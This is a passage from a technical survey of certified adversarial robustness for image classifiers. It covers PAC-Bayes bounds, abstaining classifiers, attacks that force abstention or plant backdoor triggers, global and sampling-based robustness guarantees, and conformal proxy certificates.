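The vote can require many training runs. Montasser proves that for some classes any learner that relies on repeated robust training needs at least 2^(v+1) − 1 runs, which is 2,047 when v = 10. With fewer, its adversarial risk exceeds 20% with probability at least 1/3, no matter how much data it has. For linear classifiers, a number of runs proportional to v is enough. The theory also assumes that each run finds a classifier with the fewest possible adversarial errors on its training data, but adversarial training of a neural network only approximates this.

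### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a classifier drawn at random from a distribution. The user fixes a distribution P over networks before seeing the data, for instance Gaussian noise around the initial weights. After training, the user chooses another distribution Q, such as the trained weights plus noise. With probability at least 1 − β, the average risk of a network drawn from Q satisfies

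average risk ≤ average training loss + 2√( 2(KL + ln(2N/β)) / (N − 1) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far Q has moved from P. If both are Gaussian with standard deviation s, it equals the squared distance between their centres divided by 2s². A larger s makes KL smaller but usually raises the training loss. The inequality also holds for the adversarial loss, because that loss also lies between 0 and 1.

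Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, combine PAC-Bayes with randomized smoothing. Their classifier votes over noisy weights and noisy inputs. With probability at least 1 − β, its error under ℓ2 perturbations up to a certified radius is at most a training loss plus a complexity term. The training loss counts the examples on which the correct label doesn't win the vote by a margin γ, and computing it doesn't require an attack.

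The radius in this bound may differ between inputs, so the bound doesn't directly give the adversarial risk at a fixed radius such as 0.5. Jin and colleagues also state the complexity term only up to an unspecified constant factor, so the bound can't be turned into a percentage. They use the result mainly to guide training. Both the radius and the complexity term depend on the layers' spectral norms, and a penalty that limits these norms improved certified robustness in their experiments.

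For linear regression, the adversarial loss again has an exact formula. Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*, show that a worst-case ℓ2 perturbation of size ε raises the absolute error by exactly ε‖θ‖, where θ is the weight vector. If ‖θ‖ = 2 and ε = 0.1, an error of 0.5 becomes 0.7. They build this loss into Bayesian inference, which returns a distribution over weights, and derive PAC-Bayes bounds that allow the attacker to be stronger or weaker at test time than in training. They describe the guarantees as non-trivial, but these cover a regression loss, not the adversarial risk of a classifier.

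### How large the bounds come out

For neural networks, the bounds are usually too large to be of use. Yin and colleagues note that the traditional techniques, including VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, have produced vacuous bounds for deep networks, meaning bounds that any classifier would satisfy. The formulas above show how far off they are. Here is what each one requires for a complexity term of at most 10 points with 50,000 training examples and β = 0.05:

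| Bound | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Finite list of classifiers | at most 44 weights of 32 bits each |
| Linear classifier, two classes, ε = 8/255 | training images still at an ℓ2 distance of 3.2 from the boundary after the attack |
| Vote over robust classifiers | VC dimension of at most 83 |
| PAC-Bayes | KL of at most 48 |

(The linear row assumes pixel values around 0.5 and an ℓ2 limit on the weights. The vote's row limits the average risk and assumes that the class contains a perfectly robust classifier.)

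Even a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 images has a VC dimension of about 3,000, which makes 60v/N more than 3. In the PAC-Bayes row, the whole weight vector can move less than ten noise standard deviations from its starting point, even though the network may have millions of weights. The constant 60 comes from a short proof. A more careful proof could lower it, but not by enough to cover networks of that size.

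A held-out test is better for bounding the adversarial risk of a finished network, because its margin of error doesn't depend on the number of weights. Bounds computed from training data are more useful for comparing how much data different learning methods need and for finding which properties of the weights to control during training.

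## Using certificates on live inputs

A bound on adversarial risk is an average, so it gives no guarantee about the input that has just arrived. A deployed system can get one by certifying each input as it comes in. The system returns the classifier's label if the method certifies the received input x′ at radius ε, and otherwise it abstains:

F⊥(x′) = f(x′) if the method certifies x′ at radius ε, and ⊥ (no answer) otherwise

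Mangal and colleagues call this inference-time certification. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz call it online certification, as opposed to offline certification of a test set, in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (2021).

For the classifier sign(x) with ε = 0.5, the system answers +1 when x ≥ 0.5, answers −1 when x < −0.5, and abstains otherwise. Without an attacker, it abstains on 6.1% of inputs and answers 0.6% wrongly, while the classifier alone gets 2.3% wrong.

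### What the certificate proves

The system receives only x′. An attacker may have produced it from a clean input x, which the system has no way to recover. Theorem 5.4 of Mangal and colleagues shows that this doesn't matter if the attacker's budget, the largest distance the attacker can move an input, is at most ε. Any answer the system gives is then the classifier's prediction for the clean input:

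1. The attacker moved x to x′, so ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.
2. Distance is the same in both directions, so x lies in the ball B(x′, ε).
3. The system answered, so a sound method proved that f is constant on B(x′, ε).
4. Therefore f(x′) = f(x).

The clean input doesn't need a certificate. The input 0.3 is 0.3 from the boundary, so an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can move it to −0.2. The classifier alone would answer −1 there, but the system abstains. To get a certified −1, the attacker would have to move the input below −0.5, a distance of more than 0.8.

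With randomized smoothing, the theorem applies to g, and the guarantee is probabilistic. For each received input, the chance that CERTIFY returns a label other than g's label for the clean input is at most α, provided it draws fresh noise.

Step 2 fails for some attacks that aren't additive, such as the rotations studied by Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*. Rotating a digital image requires interpolating between pixels, so rotating it back doesn't return the original. A proof that the received image keeps its label under further rotations therefore doesn't cover the clean image. Fischer et al. solve this by computing, from the received image, a set that contains every original it could have come from.

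Theorem 5.4 also limits errors. Every answer equals the clean prediction, so an attacker within the budget can't push the rate of wrong answers above the classifier's clean error rate. Here are the rates for the one-dimensional example, where the attacker has a budget of 0.5, prefers a wrong answer and otherwise tries to block the answer:

| | Right answer | No answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
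| Classifier alone, no attack | 97.7% | 0% | 2.3% |
| With abstention, no attack | 93.3% | 6.1% | 0.6% |
| Classifier alone, under attack | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| With abstention, under attack | 84.1% | 13.6% | 2.3% |

The attacker raises the system's errors from 0.6% to 2.3% by moving inputs that the classifier already mislabels farther from the boundary until they qualify for a certificate. Abstention still cuts the errors under attack by about two thirds, but the system gives fewer right answers than the classifier alone.

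### When the attacker's budget is larger than the radius

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". Their main point is that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction. Describing this as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, as people often do, assumes that the received input is clean and correctly classified. An input that an attacker has already pushed into the wrong class can also have a certificate, so a certificate doesn't show whether anyone tampered with the input.

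This is compatible with Theorem 5.4. Suppose the system receives −0.8, where the classifier answers −1 with a certified radius of 0.8:

- **Budget 0.5.** The clean input was somewhere between −1.3 and −0.3. The classifier answers −1 on that whole interval, so the attack, if there was one, had no effect on the prediction.
- **Budget 2.0.** The clean input could have been 1.2, which the classifier labels +1. The attacker moved it by 2.0 and changed the prediction. The certificate at −0.8 is still true, but its ball doesn't reach back to 1.2.

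The received input and the certificate are identical in the two cases, and only the attacker's budget differs. Cullen and colleagues accept that an attacker with a budget of at most ε can't change a certified prediction, and Mangal and colleagues assume the attacker's budget is within that limit. The two groups disagree about whether a deployer can know the budget, which no measurement of the received input can reveal.

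A cautious deployer could require a radius of 2.0. The system would then abstain at −0.8, but it would also abstain on half of all clean inputs. The theorem doesn't help against attackers who design an input from scratch, because there is no clean prediction to preserve.

The budget also depends on the norm. Cullen and colleagues warn that a certificate in one norm may not hold against an attacker who uses another. For example, an attacker who can change every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 can move the image far outside a certified ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5.

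The proof also implies that if an attack changes the prediction, its perturbation must be larger than the certified radius at the input it produces. A large radius therefore means the attacker had to make a large change in the certificate's norm, but people may still not notice it. In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, Vo, Haq and colleagues show that misclassified ImageNet images can look unaltered and still have larger certified radii than the originals. They stress that these certificates are still true, but a large radius is weak evidence that the label is right.

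Cullen and colleagues conclude that deployers can currently get reliable information only from a certificate's absence. That undervalues certificates where the attacker can make only limited changes, for example because hardware restricts how far a signal can change. A missing certificate is also ambiguous, because an input can lack one when nobody is attacking, as 6.1% of inputs do in the one-dimensional example.

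### Certified errors and missing labels

Computing certified accuracy requires the true label of every input, and an operator doesn't have these labels for live inputs. Without them, the operator can monitor only the share of inputs that receive certificates, and can't distinguish the 0.6% in the one-dimensional example that are certified but wrong from those that are certified and correct. Estimating certified accuracy after deployment requires labeling a sample of the live inputs.

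Certificates correlate with correctness. In *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*, Franco, Lorenz and colleagues tested small networks on ten classes of German traffic signs. Requiring a certificate at a small radius removed about 75% of the misclassified images and only about 11% of the correctly classified ones. In their example, correct answers fall from 90% to 80% of images and wrong answers from 8% to 2%, so the error rate among the answers given drops from about 8% to between 2% and 3%.

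The correlation weakens as the images change. Franco and colleagues measured how well certified radii separate right predictions from wrong ones, using the probability that a randomly chosen correct image has a larger radius than a randomly chosen misclassified one. A coin flip would score 50%. These are the results for their adversarially trained convolutional network:

| Test images | Accuracy | Separation of right from wrong |
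|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90.8% | 87.7% |
| Blurred | 85.7% | 82.4% |
| Rotated by up to 30° | 71.9% | 77.2% |
| Rescaled | 38.6% | 54.4% |

The network is usually wrong on the rescaled images, and its certificates barely help to distinguish the wrong answers from the right ones. An operator who trusts certified answers more than uncertified ones benefits least when the network makes the most mistakes.

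### Unfamiliar inputs

A classifier must choose one of its labels even for an input that belongs to none of its classes, and such inputs can be easy to certify. Franco and colleagues prove that ReLU networks certify almost any input if it is scaled up far enough. The argument runs as follows:

1. A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input.
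2. Moving outwards from the origin in any direction, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves.
3. In that region the gap between the top two scores normally keeps growing with distance.
4. A perturbation of fixed size can change the gap only by a fixed amount. Far enough out, no such perturbation can close it.

For example, the network with two hidden units from the section on deterministic proofs has a true ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 at (1, 0) and 99.5 at (100, 0), even if no training input was near (100, 0).

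Franco and colleagues acknowledge that this extreme is unlikely for images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. They therefore also tested networks on real images unlike those they were trained on. They gave a network trained on traffic signs CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, and checked whether certified radii could be used to distinguish the two kinds of image. Guessing would again score 50%.

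On three networks trained to resist perturbations, certificates scored between 55% and 60% at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and four standard detectors scored between 54% and 74%, so neither approach was reliable. A fourth network was also trained on unrelated images to make it unsure about unfamiliar inputs, a technique called outlier exposure. On that network, the standard detectors scored at least 97.7%, but certificates scored 18.9%, far worse than guessing. At the radius where 95% of traffic signs received a certificate, 99.3% of the CIFAR-10 photographs did too.

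A score of 18.9% means that the network was usually more stable on the photographs than on the traffic signs. A plausible reason is that outlier exposure makes the network's class scores flat on unfamiliar images, so perturbations rarely change which score is highest. On networks for handwritten digits, though, certificates did about as well as standard detectors in several comparisons. Franco and colleagues recommend running a separate detector alongside the certificates, but the certificates don't cover that detector, so an attacker may be able to fool it.

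### When the ball contains another class

Theorem 5.4 guarantees that the prediction is the same as for the clean input. This is a disadvantage if the perturbation changed what the input really shows. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call an input an invariance adversarial example when a perturbation within ε has changed its true label but not the classifier's prediction.

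Researchers tested a published MNIST network with a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, which is large enough to lighten a black pixel to 40% brightness or darken a white one to 60%. An algorithm altered 100 test digits within this limit, moving each towards the most similar digit of another class, and one of the researchers altered 50 more by hand. Forty people then labelled samples of the altered digits. The network matched the original label on 96% of the algorithm's images but matched the people's label on 63%. It agreed with people on 12% of the handmade images.

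Tramèr and colleagues accept that the 87% is mathematically correct. But if a 3 has been altered so that nearly everyone sees a 5, the system still returns "3" with a valid certificate. An operator sees an ordinary certified answer, and only a person who looks at the image will notice the error.

This weakens the earlier evidence that differently labelled images in standard data sets lie at least 2ε apart. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, so two of them usually differ by almost the full brightness range at some pixel. Images with different labels can therefore be at least 2ε apart at ε = 0.4, even though the space between them contains grey digits that people would label differently. Tramèr and colleagues attribute overly robust networks to the absence of these in-between cases from the training images.

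When the norm doesn't match human perception, no single radius suits every perturbation. In one ImageNet example, a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length leaves the bird clearly visible. A classifier whose prediction stays the same under every change of that length will still label the pineapple a goldfinch, and one whose prediction can change may mislabel the noisy bird.

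The problem seems much smaller at the radii that current methods certify on photographs. Smoothing rarely certifies an ℓ2 radius above 4 on ImageNet, and the ℓ∞ results on CIFAR-10 are mostly for 2/255 or 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which perturbations of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. But much smaller ℓ2 changes can make small objects in a photograph disappear, so a deployer should show people examples perturbed at the chosen radius before relying on it.

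### Delay and the fallback

Computing a certificate for each input delays the response to the user. Mangal and colleagues consider Lipschitz methods the best suited to live use, and smoothing, linear relaxation and constraint solving too slow. A complete method can take up to five minutes per input on a network that wasn't trained for certification. Franco and colleagues needed about 20 minutes for 1,000 images, or 1.2 seconds per image, using a fast relaxation method on a network with only 31,360 neurons.

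Stopping early or accepting an average guarantee shortens the delay of smoothing. Cullen and colleagues add that the noisy copies can run on many processors at once, which reduces the delay but not the total computation.

The deployer must also decide what happens when the system abstains. Lorenz and colleagues divide the options into two groups. One group always returns an answer, but a worse one, for example from a simple hand-written rule. If a is the share of inputs on which the system abstains, the overall accuracy is

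(1 − a) × accuracy of the model + a × accuracy of the fallback

If a model is right on 99% of the inputs it answers, and a fallback rule is right on 70% of the inputs where the model abstains, overall accuracy is 97.3% at an abstention rate of 6% and 84.5% at 50%.

The other group keeps the quality of the answers but takes more time or gives no answer. A login system can refuse access, a car can stop, and a slower certification method or a person can take over. The average time per input is then the model's time plus the abstention rate a times the fallback's time. Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a person takes about 1,000 times as long as a model. If a system receives 100,000 inputs a day and abstains on 6.1% of them, reviewing those at five seconds each takes about eight and a half hours a day, or one full-time reviewer.

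Abstention also complicates measurement, since a system that rarely answers can make almost no errors. Reports on a deployed system should therefore give the abstention rate next to the error rate. *Robust Privacy* (2026), which uses certified radii to limit what an attacker can infer about private inputs, counts every query that fails certification as an abstention, because leaving those queries out would overstate the guarantee. When it tests attacks on the model, it makes the model always return a label, since otherwise an attack might fail only because the model refused to answer. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, prove for two-class problems that abstention can increase robustness only by reducing performance on clean inputs, however the designer chooses the region where the classifier abstains.

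### Attackers who force abstention

An attacker who can't change a certified prediction may still be able to make the system abstain. The input 0.8 has a certificate at ε = 0.5, but an attacker can move it to 0.4, where the system abstains. The classifier still predicts +1 there, as it does on the clean input, so the abstention is unnecessary. *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that every defence that checks local robustness has this weakness. A complete method doesn't fix it, because the classifier really isn't robust at 0.4.

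An input x is safe from this attack if its certificate extends to 2ε, because the ε-ball around any x′ within ε of x then lies inside B(x, 2ε), where the prediction is constant. Developers can estimate the damage before deployment by measuring certified accuracy at twice the required radius. For the σ = 0.5 ImageNet classifier of Cohen and colleagues, certified accuracy is 46% at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1. A system that requires a radius of 0.5 can therefore count on correct predictions for only about 37% of images under attack.

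In the one-dimensional example, an attacker who only wants to block answers can raise the abstention rate from 6.1% to 15.7%. This increases the review work for 100,000 inputs from eight and a half hours to almost 22. With a loose certification method that proves only half the true distance, the abstention rate is 15.7% without an attacker and about 31% with one.

The damage is greater if the attacker can influence training. Lorenz and colleagues added 1% of manipulated examples to a training set so that the network would lose its certificates whenever an input contained a hidden trigger. On MNIST, one network trained for certification was still certified on 97.2% of ordinary digits at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02, but on only 33.8% of digits with the trigger. The drop reached 95 percentage points in their experiments, and the existing defences they tried had little effect. Certifying ordinary test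 images offline barely revealed the attack.

To the operator, all of these attacks look like a sudden rise in abstentions and a growing queue at the fallback. A harmless change in the inputs can look the same, so somebody has to examine the rejected inputs to tell which it is. Cullen and colleagues also advise showing certified radii only to trusted users, because a radius helps an attacker work out where the prediction can change.

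## Guarantees that cover inputs not yet seen

A system that certifies live inputs gives no guarantee about an input until it arrives. A developer may want to guarantee in advance that the classifier will be robust on every future input, or on all but a small share of them. No useful classifier can be robust on every input, but researchers have proved weaker versions of both guarantees.

### Robust at every input

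Suppose a classifier labels one input +1 and another −1. If we move from the first to the second in a straight line, in steps shorter than ε, the label must change during some step, and the input where that step starts isn't robust at radius ε. So if inputs can vary continuously, only a classifier that gives every input the same label is robust everywhere.

Allowing ties between classes makes global robustness possible in theory. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) constructs a function whose two class scores are equal across a strip between the classes, so either label is acceptable there. The paper calls such functions very artificial and concludes that global robustness of this kind "hardly ever happens at all".

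Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, call a classifier globally robust at ε if any two inputs within ε of each other get the same label, unless it abstains on at least one of them. They prove that a classifier has this property if it answers only where it can certify a radius of ε/2. If two inputs at most ε apart both get answers, their midpoint lies within ε/2 of each. Both certificates therefore cover the midpoint, so both answers match the label the classifier would give it without abstaining.

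For sign(x) and ε = 0.5, the system abstains between −0.25 and 0.25, which covers 2.8% of clean inputs. The previous section's rule, which required a certificate at the full radius of 0.5, abstained on 6.1%. The narrower strip gives a weaker guarantee. Unlike the stricter rule, it lets an attacker turn an abstention into an answer with the wrong sign, for example by moving an input from 0.2 to −0.3, where the system answers −1 although sign(0.2) is +1.

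Leino and colleagues add an "abstain" output to the network and compute it from Lipschitz margins. During training, "abstain" is never the correct label, so ordinary training favours networks that answer with a certificate. The guarantee needs no assumption about the data and covers every input, including those not yet seen. But a classifier that always abstains also satisfies the guarantee, so developers need labelled data to find out how often the system gives a useful answer. On MNIST, certified accuracy was 63% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. The guarantee also requires valid upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants, but Leino and colleagues estimate them with power iteration, which can return values that are too low.

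### Robust wherever the network is confident

Another option is to limit the promise to confident predictions. A network's confidence is usually its largest softmax value, where softmax converts the class scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, prove two versions of this promise for all inputs in a given region:

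- **Asymmetric.** If the confidence at x is at least κ, no input within ε of x gets a different label.
- **Symmetric.** If two inputs within ε of each other both have confidence of at least κ, they get the same label.

Suppose sign(x) reports a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−4|x|)), which is the true probability that its label is right. At ε = 0.5, the asymmetric version holds for any κ above 88.1%, the confidence at a distance of 0.5 from the boundary. The symmetric version holds for any κ above 73.1%, the confidence at a distance of 0.25, so it covers more predictions. It suits a system that sends uncertain predictions to a person.

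The proof has to compare two runs of the network, at x and at x′, for every possible pair. Bounding the two runs separately is too crude. Take the two-unit network from the section on deterministic proofs, with both inputs between 0 and 1 and an allowed change of 0.1 to each. A relaxation of one run puts the score between −1 and 2, so two separate runs could apparently differ by 3. Following the difference through the layers gives a much better limit. Each ReLU's input changes by at most 0.2, so its output does too, and the score changes by at most 0.4. (The true maximum is 0.2.)

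Athavale and colleagues use a more precise version of this idea to verify networks with up to 500 ReLU units and 561 inputs, whereas the earlier method handled at most 15 units. Their test cases include a particle classifier used at CERN and an activity recognizer for wearable devices. These networks are still far smaller than image classifiers.

### Sampling to limit the exceptions

For larger networks, researchers accept a small share of exceptions and estimate it from a sample. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, treat robustness as a function of confidence:

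1. Draw m inputs independently from D.
2. For each input, record the network's confidence and a robustness radius, which comes from any method that checks one input at a time.
3. Choose a radius r and a confidence κ. A counterexample is an input with a confidence of at least κ and a radius below r.
4. If the sample contains no counterexample, conclude that a new input from D is a counterexample with probability below a tolerance τ.

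The conclusion can be wrong if the sample is unlucky. With probability at least 1 − β, it is right for every r and κ at once, provided that

m ≥ 2/(τ ln 2) × ( ln(1/β) + 2 ln(2m) − ln(1 − e^(−mτ/8)) )

The number m appears on both sides, so a computer solves for the smallest value that works. The proof imagines a second sample of the same size:

1. For any choice of r and κ, the counterexamples form a quarter-plane in a plot of confidence against radius. Suppose one quarter-plane has a probability of at least τ, but the first sample misses it. The second sample then has at least mτ/2 points there with probability at least 1 − e^(−mτ/8).
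2. Shuffle all 2m points and deal them out again into two samples. The chance that mτ/2 given points all land in the second sample is at most 2^(−mτ/2).
3. Quarter-planes can pick out at most (2m)² different subsets of the 2m points. By the union bound, the probability of missing any quarter-plane this large is at most (2m)² · 2^(−mτ/2) / (1 − e^(−mτ/8)). Setting this to at most β gives the formula.

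The exponent 2 is the VC dimension of quarter-planes. Image size, the number of classes and network size don't appear, because each input contributes only two numbers. With τ = 0.01% and β = 0.5%, m is 989,534. A single pair of r and κ fixed in advance would need about 53,000 inputs, so covering all pairs takes about 19 times as many.

The tolerance τ is a share of all inputs, which makes it useless at very high confidence. If only one input in 20,000 reaches κ, counterexamples are rarer than 0.01% even if every such input is fragile. Blohm and colleagues therefore also require that at least a share p of inputs reach κ, and obtain

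P( radius < r, given confidence ≥ κ ) < τ/p

With τ = 0.01% and p = 1%, the limit is 1% of confident inputs. The same sample determines how high κ can be: at least about 13,100 of the 989,534 inputs, or 1.3%, must exceed it. This estimate can also fail, so each of the two steps gets half of a total β of 1%.

The result is a lookup table that lists, for each confidence, the smallest radius among the sampled inputs that were at least that confident. A new input gets a radius after one run of the network, but that radius can be too large. In the one-dimensional example, if no sampled input lies between 0.500 and 0.502 from the boundary, a new input at 0.501 gets a radius of 0.502 from the table, slightly more than its true radius. With 60 steps in the table and τ = 0.01%, fewer than 0.6% of new inputs get too large a radius.

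The guarantee also covers only inputs drawn from D, which excludes attacked inputs, and the model may assign an attacked input a wrong label with high confidence. The theorem limits how many confidently classified clean inputs an attacker can flip, but a system that receives a confidently classified input can't conclude that the clean version would get the same label.

### How well the sampling guarantee held

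Blohm and colleagues ran the method 230 times on 40 networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, with between 39,000 and 9.5 million parameters. For some MNIST networks they computed the radii by linear relaxation, which never overstates a radius. This is slow, so they used 31,635 inputs and a limit of 5%. For the other runs, including all those on CIFAR-10, they took the radius to be the distance at which a gradient attack first succeeded. That distance is never smaller than the true radius, so the 1% limit in these runs applies to how often this attack succeeds.

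When checked on 10,000 test images, 211 of the 230 runs stayed within the limit at every confidence level. In the worst run, 1.7% of confident images were exceptions, against a limit of 1%. The largest adversarially trained network took about five hours per run on a desktop computer.

The theorem doesn't quite apply to these experiments, because the inputs weren't independent draws from D. Blohm and colleagues added Gaussian noise to held-out training images, so the 989,534 CIFAR-10 inputs came from only 10,000 photographs. If one photograph in 10,000 is of a kind on which the network is fragile, a set of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing none, however many noisy copies one makes.

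The guarantee also has a version for samples from a slightly different distribution. If the probabilities of any event under the two distributions differ by at most Λ, the limit becomes (τ + Λ)/(p − Λ). With Λ = 0.1%, the 1% limit rises to 12%, and with Λ = 1% the formula gives no limit. The distribution of noisy copies of 10,000 photographs probably differs from the distribution of new photographs by far more than 1%, so the evidence for real images comes from the check on the test set.

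### Counting bad points in the ball

Sampling requires a source of realistic inputs. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses a probabilistic program, a generator built from random variables that may depend on one another. The program generates handwritten characters in 50 classes and can produce any number of independent samples. It replaces D with a distribution that people can inspect, but the results apply to real characters only if the program imitates them well.

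Li and colleagues also relax the definition of robustness. For each character, they estimate the local risk, which is the share of points in the perturbation ball where the prediction changes. A character counts as robust if its local risk is at most a threshold t. The cumulative robustness curve plots the share of robust characters against t. At t = 0, the definition is essentially the usual one.

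Random sampling can't measure a local risk of one in ten billion, so the estimate uses multi-level splitting, which reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. It starts with 200 random perturbations, keeps the 10% that come closest to changing the prediction, makes varied copies of them and repeats. If this takes ten rounds, the local risk is roughly one in ten billion. Because splitting is slow, it is applied to only 60 characters. A regression fitted to those results predicts the local risk of the other characters from the average and spread of their scores under random perturbation.

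With 800 characters, this took just under two hours. About 95.0% of characters passed at t = 10⁻⁵, 86.4% at 10⁻¹⁰ and 73.5% at 10⁻¹⁵. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 4.8 points at 95% confidence, but that accounts only for the random sampling of characters. No proven bound covers the regression's errors, so these figures are estimates, not guarantees.

Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, average over the ball as well as over inputs. Their "tower robustness" is the probability that the classifier is right at a random point in the ball around a random input. They test each input to see whether the share of wrong points is at most t, allowing an error probability α, and combine the results. If a share Q of inputs pass, tower robustness is above

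(1 − t) × (Q − α)/(1 + α)

A classifier that passes on every input gets a lower bound of only 73.6% when t and α are both 0.1, and 97.0% when both are 0.01. The best CIFAR-10 network in the comparison reached a lower bound of over 90.6% at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. An easier way to measure the same quantity is to draw one random neighbour for each of 10,000 test images, count the correct answers and compute a binomial interval, which at 90.6% extends about 0.6 points on each side.

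Neither measure limits what an attacker can do. If a linear classifier adds up 784 pixel values and an input's sum is 390ε above the boundary, an attacker can change the label by lowering every pixel by ε/2, which lowers the sum by 392ε. But by Hoeffding's inequality, fewer than one in 10⁴² random points in the ball change the label, so the input would pass at every threshold in Li and colleagues' experiments. In the other direction, Mu and Lim prove that certified accuracy from a deterministic method is a lower bound on tower robustness.

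### A cheap test with a limited error rate

The proxy certificates of Zargarbashi and colleagues, which the section on randomized smoothing introduced as a way to save computation, do cover attacked inputs. The system picks a label by majority vote over 50 noisy copies. It then runs the network on one more noisy copy and approves the label if its score is above a threshold λ. Before deployment, the developers choose λ from m unlabelled inputs, usually 200 to 500:

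1. Run the full smoothing certificate on each input. If it certifies a clean input at radius r, no attacker within r can flip that prediction, so approving it can't be a mistake.
2. Run the cheap test on one noisy copy of each input that has no certificate.
3. Choose the lowest λ for which (1 + number of uncertified inputs approved)/(m + 1) is at most a chosen level.

This method, conformal risk control, assumes that the clean input behind a future query is exchangeable with the m calibration inputs, meaning every ordering of the m + 1 inputs is equally likely. The new input is then no more likely than the others to be a false approval, and the 1 in the formula allows for the case where it is.

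The attacker perturbs the input after calibration, so the calibration level must allow for the perturbation. By the same argument as in randomized smoothing, if the quick test approves a clean input with probability q, it approves any input within distance r of it with probability at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r/σ). To keep false approvals under attack to at most 5%, Zargarbashi and colleagues calibrate at the stricter level Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ), which is 2.7% for r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5. The bound is concave in q, so applying it to the average q does not understate the average approval rate under attack.

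The guarantee is that, on average, the system approves a flipped prediction on at most 5% of future inputs. Here is how it compares with ordinary smoothing on ImageNet at r = 0.14:

| | Full smoothing | Cheap test alone | Cheap test, then smoothing if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network runs for the certificate | 1,950 | 1 | 779 on average |
| Network runs including the label | 2,000 | 51 | 829 on average |
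| Images approved | 70.06% | 56.11% | 72.35% |
| Approved without a full certificate | 0% | 2.29% | 2.29% |

The measured error of 2.29% is below both the 5% limit and the 2.7% calibration level. The combined system approves 72.35% of images, which is the 70.06% that smoothing alone approves plus this 2.29%. The extra images may still be robust, but nobody has proved it. As a share of approvals, the error is higher, at 4.1% for the low-compute test alone.

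The low-compute test approved the correct label on 48.53% of images. The best deterministic method in the comparison, a LipNeXt network, certified 41.2% with a single run, but each of its certificates is a proof for that image. The gap between the low-compute test and full smoothing grows with the radius. At a radius of 0.5, the test approved 29.01% of images and smoothing certified 54.65%. At 0.75, calibration failed. The stricter level at that radius is 0.083%, and because of the 1 in the formula, the test needs about 1,200 calibration inputs to approve anything.

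Zargarbashi and colleagues also tested the method under attack on CIFAR-10, where false approvals stayed below 1% at every radius from 0.06 to 0.5. Unlike the 5% limit, that result depends on how strong the attack was.

The 5% is also an average over calibration sets, but a developer normally calibrates only once. In an experiment with 500 random calibration sets of 500 CIFAR-10 images each, the error at r = 0.12 averaged 2.80%, with a standard deviation of 0.76 points. The calibration level was 2.97%, so a large minority of the sets gave a threshold whose error exceeded it. With 5,000 images per set, the standard deviation fell to 0.34 points.

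### What each method covers

The methods differ in what is random, what they assume about the data and whether they protect a single input:

| Method | What is random | Assumption about the data | Is a single input protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstaining classifier (Leino and colleagues) | nothing | none | yes, if the system answers |
| Proof for confident predictions (Athavale and colleagues) | nothing | inputs lie in the verified region | yes, if the confidence is high enough |
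| Sampling by confidence (Blohm and colleagues) | the sample and the next input | independent draws from D | no |
| Cumulative robustness curve (Li and colleagues) | generated inputs and points in the ball | the generator matches real inputs | no |
| Tower robustness (Mu and Lim) | test inputs and points in the ball | independent draws from D | no |
| Proxy certificate (Zargarbashi and colleagues) | calibration inputs, noise and the next input | clean inputs are exchangeable with the calibration inputs | no |

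In the first row, protection means that an attacker within ε can't change the system's answer to a different one. The attacker may still be able to cause a wrong answer at an input where the system would otherwise have abstained.

### When one class gets most of the errors

The last four methods give marginal guarantees, so the errors may fall mostly on one class or on one kind of input. Zargarbashi and colleagues measured this for proxy certificates on CIFAR-10. At r = 0.12, the calibration level was 2.97%, and four of the ten classes exceeded it:

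| Class | Images approved | Approved without a full certificate | Share of approvals without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 62.1% | 3.46% | 5.6% |
| Ship | 66.0% | 2.51% | 3.8% |
| Deer | 25.4% | 3.16% | 12.4% |
| Cat | 23.0% | 2.75% | 12.0% |
| All classes | 47.0% | 2.80% | 5.95% |

When all images of each class are counted, trucks had the highest error rate, but an approved deer was more than twice as likely as an approved truck to lack a full certificate. The errors also cluster just above the threshold. Images with scores between 0.66 and 0.88 had an error rate of 10% to 11%, compared with 0.1% for the tenth of images with the highest scores. An operator should therefore trust an approved cat with a score near the threshold much less than the 5% would justify.

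The sampling method of Blohm and colleagues has the same weakness. Its 1% limit on fragile inputs applies to all confident inputs together, so a class that makes up 1% of them could be entirely fragile. In future work, they plan to use the predicted class as well as the confidence.

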